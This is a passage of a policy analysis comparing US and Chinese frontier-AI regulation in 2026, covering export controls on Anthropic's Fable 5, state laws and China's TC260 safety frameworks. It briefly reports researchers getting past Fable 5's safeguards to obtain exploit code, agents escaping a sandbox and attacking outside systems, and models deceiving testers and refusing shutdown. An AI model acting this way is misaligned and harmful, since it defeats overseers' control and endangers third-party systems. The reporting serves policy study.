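Trump signed a further order on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made vetting before release mandatory, and a later one would have given the government 90 days of access to each model. Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence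 Innovation and Security*, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before they give it to other trusted partners. Its section on frontier models expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the arrangement covers, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help to make a biological virus but was poor at hacking, although CAISI might still test that model under its own agreements. Officials finished the details in August. They had still not published them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

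### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, meant for general use, has strong protections against requests for help with hacking, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company three days later to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

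A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

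Anthropic has an obvious interest in this version of events. The government had not published the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so outsiders could not easily check the company's account against the government's reasons. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after it improved them, and agreed that they were extremely strong. The company also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless.

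The legal basis was export control law, which restricts sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department cited two powers. It can set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

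Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had held that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. There was also no precedent for using the rules on military intelligence to cover every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

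The government eased its restrictions in stages, letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifting the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as an uneasy truce and cites a Politico report that Anthropic had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Also on 26 June, another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

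This severe intervention came ten days after an order that created no licensing requirement. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, whereas a Chinese company applying to file a chatbot at least knows how many questions it has to answer. Anthropic had worked with the US government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this did not protect it afterwards. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

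### The White House Accord and the bill in Congress

After AI systems hacked into outside networks over the summer, the administration chose a gentler approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four commitments. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent external auditor will assess them, and an independent committee of the board will oversee both.

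These commitments address several of the dangers missing from China's 31 risks, and they begin during training, before there is a product to file. But they are promises, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the Accord appears to have no legal force and that the federal task force Trump announced five days later has no stated role in enforcing it. The companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no single testing method. The Accord therefore deserves the same caution as the pledge 17 Chinese companies signed in 2024.

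The companies' plans now at least have dates to check them against. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report of 4 December, reports that the companies promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. They want the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027.

Congress is considering stronger requirements. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft law covering companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would have to publish safety plans, let licensed auditors inspect them every six months, and disclose the results of risk assessments before each release. Fines could reach $1 million per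 violation per day. The draft would also establish CAISI in law and give it $300 million over three years.

In return, states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how companies build AI models. The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to Trahan's office, the act would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

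The midterm elections in November gave Democrats majorities in both houses, and the FRONTIER Act may now become stricter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. The bill had not become law at the start of December, and any version would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

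### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden used. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. The legislature passed SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed the stricter 2024 liability bill.

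SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

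SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety policy, which it calls a "frontier AI framework". By the time they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

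Each violation of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million, which is small for a company worth hundreds of billions, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The law also sets no minimum safety standard. Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, and it can change its policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a company for breaking its promises, so a company that promised very little would be harder to penalize.

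New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. New York's law is stricter on some points. Large developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations, and a new office in the state's financial regulator oversees the companies.

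The newest state laws concern independent audits of AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 requires these audits from 2028, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. Auditing frontier models is a new field, and a company could hire an auditor who is incompetent or too lenient. California addressed this problem in 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, which create what Crowell & Moring calls a validation process for AI auditors.

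The Trump administration has tried to stop states from making such rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that Commerce's evaluation had stalled while states kept legislating. An executive order cannot overturn a state law on its own, since that requires Congress or the courts.

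### The two systems side by side

The table separates the federal government from the states because they often pursue opposing policies. The Chinese column describes the filing system for services offered to the public, which is the main check on a chatbot before launch.

| | China | US federal government | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding measures, with test criteria in a recommended standard | Voluntary testing and Accord; binding export controls, used case by case | Binding statutes |
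| What triggers a duty | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion | No general trigger; an order to a particular company | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million (California, New York) |
| Risks covered | 31 risks, mainly political content, discrimination, and commercial and personal rights | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical dangers | CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control |
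| Checks before release | Compulsory assessment and filing | Only if the developer agrees | Developer publishes its own risk assessment; no approval needed |
| Who checks | The company tests; the CAC reviews the filing | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies; auditors hired under the Accord | The developer; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Penalties | Warnings, suspension of service, fines under other laws | None for breaking the Accord; export-control penalties for defying an order | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York |
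| Public disclosure | Names and filing numbers of approved services | No general duty to publish test results | Safety policies and summaries of risk assessments |

### One model under both systems

Suppose a large company trains a new model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The model is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, including previously unknown flaws in widely used browsers. The company plans to offer it to the public as a chatbot.

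In China, the company's engineers can use the model internally for months without filing anything, though an ethics committee must review the project. Before launch, the company puts the chatbot through the filing tests, which require it to check whether the chatbot will insult a national hero but not whether it can hack into a bank.

A CAC official who had read about the model's hacking ability might ask for more tests before accepting the filing. But the standard doesn't require the company to measure this ability or the official to ask about it, so the model could go on sale with its most dangerous capability untested.

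In California, the company's duties begin earlier. It must already have a published safety policy, and it must report to the state on catastrophic risks from its own use of the model. When it releases the model, it publishes a summary of its assessment. It does not need the state's permission for the release, even if the assessment is alarming.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves a gap. It clearly covers a model that attacks a power grid without meaningful human oversight, but it fits less well if the model only shows a human hacker where the grid is weak and he carries out the attack himself. The worry about Fable 5 was close to this second case. A cautious company would assess both dangers, but the law's wording gives it a stronger reason to assess the first.

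In Washington, the company could ask the NSA whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model" and let federal agencies examine it for up to 30 days. It could also decline, but after what happened to Anthropic, few companies would do so lightly, because the Commerce Department might order them to cut off foreign users a few days after launch. If the model then caused a serious incident, the company would have to report it to California and, from 2027, to New York.

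If the company never offered the model to the public, it would not have to file in China, but it would still need the ethics review. In California, it would still have to follow its safety policy and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state.

### "State control" against "no regulation"

China requires a check before the public can use a chatbot, and the United States does not. A Chinese regulator can keep an ordinary service off the market for failing a test, while American developers can release a model after writing their own tests. Americans on both sides of the regulation debate often believe that China controls its AI companies and the United States leaves its own alone, and the table supports about half of that view.

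On catastrophic risk, however, the comparison is nearly reversed. The American states have enforceable duties that explicitly cover CBRN weapons and loss of control, while China has no binding rule for developers that does so, only guidance and voluntary standards. The Chinese state most tightly controls what a chatbot tells the public, and has much looser control over what a laboratory does with a powerful model before release.

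American freedom from regulation also has limits that no statute describes. Xi could stop a product launch in an afternoon, and the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5's users worldwide with one letter, sent late on a Friday. In the American case, the company could publish its objections the same day, and a customer could go to court. Those differences are important, but they concern how a government may use its power over developers, and both governments have that power.

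American rules are still not strict. SB 53 has no minimum safety standard, New York's law is not yet in force, Illinois's audits are more than a year away, and Congress could replace all three. A developer could comply with the state laws and still release a dangerous model. Anyone who claims that one country has guardrails and the other doesn't has to specify which risk and which government they mean.

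### What each government wants from AI

China decides which services must file by their influence on public opinion. That test suits a government whose first concern is political control, but it would be a poor way to look for bioweapons risks.

Beijing also wants AI to spread through the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Filing therefore has to be quick enough to handle hundreds of companies a year, and exemptions for research and business use keep the burden off factories and laboratories. A long safety review of every model would conflict with the plan, but a review of only the few most capable models would not.

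The third priority is self-reliance, which requires Chinese chips, software and models that foreigners cannot cut off. American policy has strengthened the case for it. Lau and colleagues recount that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. In November, Commerce moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. While the supply of foreign chips is this uncertain, even a Chinese official who is not hostile to safety rules could resist one that would slow domestic developers.

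The federal government prioritizes innovation and staying ahead of China. Trump begins his June order by crediting American success to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The strongest federal rules control who may have the technology. They restrict chip exports and, briefly, restricted access to a model. The federal government is much more likely to contact a developer about its foreign customers than about how it tests a model before using it internally.

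Federalism explains most of the other differences between the two systems. California can regulate frontier developers because many of the leading ones are based there, and it can do so even while the president opposes regulation. China also has local rules and experiments, but no province could keep a frontier safety law that the central government opposed. American safety advocates have several chances to pass a law, which their opponents then have several chances to override, so companies have to plan for both outcomes.

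### Public worry in the two countries

Surveys usually find that Chinese people are more positive about AI than Americans are. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States, one of the largest gaps in the survey. This fits the common impression that China is relaxed about AI.

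However, the question is a poor measure of concern about catastrophe. Someone can think that translation apps and driver assistance do more good than harm and still worry about an AI-designed virus. Ipsos also surveyed people online, and cautions that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The sample probably overrepresents people who benefit from new technology. Some respondents may also be wary of criticising a technology their government promotes, though the survey cannot show how many.

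In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about worry more directly. It asked people in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The United States tied with Italy for the highest share of people who were more concerned, at 50%. Pew did not survey China, so its results cannot be compared with a Chinese figure, but they make it unlikely that the American result in the Ipsos survey was due to the question's wording.

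Americans' worries have begun to affect elections. In an exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The poll combined AI and data centres, so a voter angry about his electricity bill would have given the same answer as one afraid of losing control of AI. Politicians will probably respond to both concerns, and the new majorities in Congress have promised bills on each.

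Chinese leaders do not face a comparable election, but they watch public opinion closely, and the rules on AI companions for children suggest that they respond to the public's everyday worries. The surveys show little sign of public pressure in China for rules on catastrophic risk, so any such rules are likely to start with the leadership and its expert advisers.

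## What do Chinese leaders, regulators and scientists say about catastrophic AI risk?

Chinese leaders now mention loss of control in public, and regulators have begun to describe it in some detail. Both say much less about CBRN misuse, which comes up mainly in technical guidance. Their statements vary widely in authority, and the word "control" is nearly as ambiguous in Chinese policy as *anquan*.

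### Leaders' statements before July 2026

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a long decision at its Third Plenum, a meeting that usually sets the direction of economic reform. One clause called on the state to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Few Chinese policy documents have more authority, because ministries have to work out how to implement such a decision.

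The clause is too short to show which dangers the Committee had in mind, but it appears in a passage on public safety, alongside food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The Committee covered the management of generative AI separately, in a passage on online content, so the party's drafters did not treat AI *anquan* and censorship as a single subject.

Ding Xuexiang made the remark about brakes, which Tse quotes, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He is a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership, so the remark was almost certainly prepared. He also warned that disorderly competition between countries could become a "grey rhino", a large and obvious danger that people neglect. His audience was foreign, and the comparison with a car suits a government that wants speed as well as safety, since a driver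 who intends to go fast needs working brakes.

The Politburo's study sessions have a domestic audience. An expert lectures the party's two dozen most senior officials, Xi gives instructions, and state media publish a summary. At the session on AI in April 2025, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He gave another warning in January 2026, at a session on future technologies in general, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a discussion of his later remarks by five specialists on Chinese technology policy.

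### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in the conference's nine-year history. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asked how people are to "get along with thinking machines" and called on governments to ensure "that AI is always under human control". He also said they must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, writes in DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

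The remark is more significant because Xi made it in public, to his own officials as well as to foreigners. Outsiders usually see only summaries of what he says about AI to the Politburo. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, points out that Chinese leaders used to put safety last in their remarks on AI, often as a formality. In Shanghai, Xi made it the second of his four main points.

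Much of that passage was not new. The request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response repeats the instructions of April 2025. Xi mentioned "abuses and malicious use" but not biological or chemical weapons. The speech offered little in the way of money, staff or orders. Xi made several specific promises, including 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, but none concerned safety research or model testing.

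Translating the Chinese text takes judgment, partly because *anquan* can mean either safety or security. In the bilingual text published by Yunnan province's foreign affairs office, the English version says China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while the Chinese gives development and *anquan* equal weight. Xi also uses *anquan* in one paragraph both for keeping AI controllable and for the national security of rival states. A listener could fairly conclude that he was worried about both rogue AI and American export controls.

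### What other officials said afterwards

Chinese officials copy Xi's wording closely. In September, TC260, the standards committee, began the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) with a sentence word for word from his speech, and presented the document as an attempt to answer four questions he had asked. The next day the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to a question about American researchers' warnings of extinction by calling for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). This repetition shows that Xi's words matter to the bureaucracy, but it is not independent evidence that Guo or anyone else in Beijing has thought about the danger.

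Statements that go beyond the formula are more informative. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes, the closed environments used for testing, and attack outside systems in real use. This is a specific failure unrelated to political speech, and it closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done in July, when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

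The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about a different threat on 13 September. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, he warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chen worries that a rival might use a powerful model against China, and many American officials have the same worry about Chinese models.

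Official Chinese documents contain little about AI and weapons. The government's white paper on arms control raised the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, but AI Safety in China noted that it did not address other ways AI could contribute to CBRN or cyber misuse. TC260 has covered the subject more fully.

### Three versions of the safety framework

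TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance and during China's annual cybersecurity week. Each version lists risks, technical countermeasures, and recommendations for government and industry, but none is law. TC260 called the original "technical guidance", according to China Daily (2024). Legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark.

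| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | AI could help malicious actors get knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons | Fuller warning that extremists could acquire weapons knowledge; keep such material out of training data | Keeps the catastrophic risks debated in the United States, according to OhmyNews |
| Open models | No authoritative discussion of their risks | Defects spread to later models; criminals can train "malicious models" more easily | Stronger management of open-source and supply-chain safety |
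| Loss of control | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control | Adds a principle of preventing loss of control, and emergency shutdown mechanisms | Keeps the principle; adds a framework for managing AI agents |
| Recursive self-improvement | Self-replication, but no cycle of self-improvement | A sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence | Named as a trend that is already visible |
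| Requests to developers | General advice | More than 30 measures for developers, operators and users | Guidelines for each stage, plus identities, limited permissions and human approval for agents |

TC260 already wrote in the original version that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, replicated itself, became self-aware and sought power, according to The Straits Times. But the document offered developers little help in preventing this. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), an English text of version 1.0 from a European project on Chinese standards, spreads responsibility among developers, service providers and users, and relies on a mix of government oversight, industry self-regulation and public scrutiny. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls version 1.0 a "declaration" and its successor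 an "instruction manual".

Under version 2.0 of the manual, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and those who deploy AI should check outside tools for vulnerabilities and keep logs. According to Sheehan and Singer's 2025 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, TC260 warned in the manual that extremists and terrorists might acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, partly through systems that look up documents while they answer. Its countermeasure was to exclude sensitive material from the training data. That would do little about those systems, because a model can look up a document it was never trained on.

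Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. If a widely used open model has a flaw, every company that adapts the model may inherit the flaw. TC260's proposal again fell short of the risks it described. It asked for better assessment of how flaws spread, which doesn't address criminals who train a malicious version on purpose.

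To guard against loss of control, version 2.0 recommended that people keep the final say at critical stages and that systems have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These are sensible precautions against a malfunctioning AI, but they work only if someone notices the problem in time and the system responds to the switch. By the next edition, TC260 was discussing models that had deceived their testers and refused to shut down, according to the Korean news site OhmyNews (*중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*).

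In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same, until progress outruns the people supervising it. It wrote that AI already shows a tendency to accelerate itself in this way, and that whether its speed and direction will exceed human prediction and control deserves "attention and vigilance". TC260 was now describing a process under way, whereas a year earlier it had imagined an unexpected leap at some point in the future. Many researchers at American laboratories would accept the new description.

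Its most detailed new advice is about agents, and OhmyNews compares it to personnel management. The rules are that an organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, have a person approve dangerous operations, and withdraw the agent's credentials when it is retired. Following them would make it harder for a rogue agent to damage the organisation. The rules are meant to contain an agent whatever it is trying to do, and they don't require the organisation to find out why it misbehaved.

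Version 3.0 also covers much more than catastrophe. According to OhmyNews, its risks include threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity, and TC260 counts supply disruptions caused by foreign export controls among AI's "inherent" safety risks. The framework's statement of principles calls innovation the "first" task, and preventing risks the starting point and goal of the framework. These two statements fit together awkwardly, but both suit a document that has to satisfy an industry ministry and a security ministry.

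### How high a priority?

A risk that appears in all three frameworks may still be a low priority. CAICT, the state-affiliated institute, has ranked its concerns more openly than most Chinese bodies. In a report on AI safety, it accepted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might escape human control. But it rated this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China.

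CAICT's ranking is the best official evidence that Chinese institutions do not treat loss of control as urgent. It isn't evidence that they ignore the risk, since CAICT considered it and based the ranking on a forecast, which should change with new evidence. Within months CAICT had added loss of control, deception and model self-awareness to its voluntary safety benchmark, and by September TC260 was writing about self-acceleration in the present tense. CAICT may now rank the risk higher, but it may also have expanded the benchmark because testers had learned to measure more things.

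CAICT generally sees safety as serving growth. In the foreword to its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, it argues that industry can develop sustainably only if a "safety core" is built into the "flywheel" of development. American technology companies commonly express a similar view.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society, presents two observers' differing impressions of Chinese regulators from the Shanghai conference. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that Chinese authorities still focus mainly on content and information security. His contacts close to the regulators defined safety as security and information control, and he found that they paid comparatively little attention to CBRN misuse. He expects American proposals about loss of control to fail in Beijing, but thinks proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing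 AI might succeed.

Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, calls Xi's safety remarks "groundbreaking" and thinks the meaning of *anquan* is beginning to widen. He quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me".

Graylin and Triolo seem to have drawn on different sources that week. Graylin had talked to people who know what regulators check, while Triolo mostly describes laboratories and institutes that study frontier risks. Graylin's account better fits the filing system, which covers 31 risks but has no test for weapons. His prediction about loss of control has held up less well, because the CAC, the Foreign Ministry and TC260 all raised the subject within two months. However, he was predicting what Beijing would negotiate about, which is harder to change than the language it uses.

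### How scientists raised the subject

The Chinese scientists who warned about catastrophic AI risk were well placed to reach officials. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Xi wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his teaching and research, but the letter was not about the dangers of AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction, and now leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, chairs a government-appointed committee of experts on AI governance.

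Xue's committee provides the clearest example of experts' wording reaching Xi. In September 2021 it published ethical norms stating that AI must always remain under human control, and Xi used the same words in Shanghai almost five years later. TC260 likewise adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle ten months before Xi used the phrase in his speech. His speechwriters evidently borrow wording from the technical bodies, which then cite him as their authority.

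Chinese and Western scientists also developed their views together. In October 2023 Yao and Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The group has met five times, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to the Tsinghua institute (2026). At the Beijing meeting in March 2024 it proposed "red lines", including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

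Six months later TC260 put self-replication and power-seeking into version 1.0 of its framework. It had already mentioned AI that copies itself in February 2024, before the Beijing meeting, so the framework is not clear evidence that the scientists persuaded the regulators. The idea probably reached the committee by several routes, including foreign papers that its members could read.

The group's latest statement, signed in London in April 2026, is mostly about misuse. It warns that within a year people with limited technical skill could have some of the cyberattack capabilities of a state, and asks governments to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. After talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, Tsinghua CISS published a volume in March with essays on how terrorists and criminal groups might misuse frontier AI.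 Chinese security scholars seem to find misuse easier to discuss than loss of control. Governments already have police, border controls and treaties to deal with terrorists, and discussing misuse doesn't require Beijing or Washington to admit that its own companies are the problem.

Some scientists have helped make policy as well as commenting on it. The CAC published a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory on version 2.0 of the framework. China Daily reported that Wang described a shift from only preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, and listed "the long-term survival of humanity" among the framework's aims. In another expert explainer, which Sheehan and Singer cite, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology considered bringing existential risks into policy one of the most important changes. The CAC put Wang's commentary on its own website,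 which suggests that it doesn't regard talk of human survival as a Western distraction.

### What CnAISDA can and cannot do

CnAISDA is a network that gave these scientists and institutes a common name. After Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, foreign officials wanted to know whom to invite from China, and the network became the answer. Its members include CAICT, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Triolo argues that it was a mistake to look for a single Chinese safety institute, because Beijing often divides work on a strategic technology among several overlapping bodies. In his account, the tools for testing models are built in Shanghai, while the institutes in Beijing define which risks matter.

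In July 2025 the network hosted a session at the World AI Conference with four Turing Award winners (Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and David Patterson) and an address by an official from the state planning agency's innovation centre. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2025) reports that CAICT and other bodies used the occasion to publish a new framework of company commitments. The framework added promises on international cooperation and on guarding against frontier risks to the pledge of December 2024.

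CnAISDA lacks power over developers, and its most capable member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is in a similar position. Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings influence whether the CAC accepts a filing. The laboratory also develops models, so if Alibaba or DeepSeek shared an unreleased model with it, they would be sharing it with a competitor. CAISI cannot compel companies either, but its agreements let it see some models early.

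Geopolitechs expected a new international body in Shanghai to take over CnAISDA's role. That body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, now exists and has 29 founding countries, none of them a major Western democracy. However, Graylin describes its work as training and infrastructure for developing countries. No one has assigned it to test whether a Chinese model can help make a virus. CnAISDA still took part in technical and policy discussions at the 2026 conference.

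### Does "control" mean alignment or politics?

Arcesati doubts that Xi was talking about alignment, the term Western researchers use for making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. She writes that "controllability" has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years and can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay in which human control seemed to have an even broader meaning, the preservation of human judgment and power in an age of AI.

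That range of meanings explains why the same officials can call for control over AI while promoting it in every industry. A ministry that calls for controllable AI may simply want Chinese chips. The range doesn't explain the newer phrase, "loss of control", so well. That would be an odd way to describe dependence on Nvidia, and the sandbox escapes Wang Lihong describes are plainly not a supply chain problem.

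Arcesati finds one hint of concern about how models themselves work, in Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks". Kristy Loke, who also wrote for the Asia Society, thinks the two overlap with American worries about misalignment and misuse. The terms come from TC260's framework, where they cover many other risks as well as alignment. "Inherent" risks include biased data, leaks of personal information and foreign export controls as well as unexplainable behaviour. Geopolitechs' summary lists an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control among the "derivative", or secondary, risks, alongside job losses and electricity consumption.

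Sheehan and Singer suggest why the party might not need to separate the two meanings. They describe its fear that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". If nobody can shut down an AI agent, the party can't either, so even a purely political motive would produce some concern about rogue systems. The two meanings differ when a model does exactly what its owner wants. The party loses no control, for example, when the Chinese state owns such a model and uses it for surveillance.

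The China Media Project's view that shared words hide different aims helps explain why binding rules concentrate on content and why TC260 puts ideological security in the same document as bioweapons. But the China Media Project's own earlier article, *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), reported that version 1.0 of the framework considered the possibility of an AI trying to seize control from humans. A regulator interested only in censoring political speech had no reason to write that passage, let alone expand it twice.

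TC260 could have written the framework for foreigners, since it publishes it in English as well as Chinese. Lu gives a similar explanation for Xi's speech, that Chinese leaders have an incentive to show they share international concerns because Chinese models have come close to the frontier and China wants other countries to adopt them. This fits the speech's timing and the choice of an international conference. It is less convincing for the framework, which TC260 releases at a domestic event, and for Politburo sessions, which foreigners cannot attend. Lu also suggests a less cynical explanation, that officials saw the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind.

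Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was meant mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, and that Beijing may be giving real weight to rhetoric that had been mostly symbolic. Their strongest evidence is the work that followed version 1.0, which a document written for show would not normally produce. Four months after releasing it, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards were in force by the following autumn. TC260 also invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks ten days after version 2.0 appeared.

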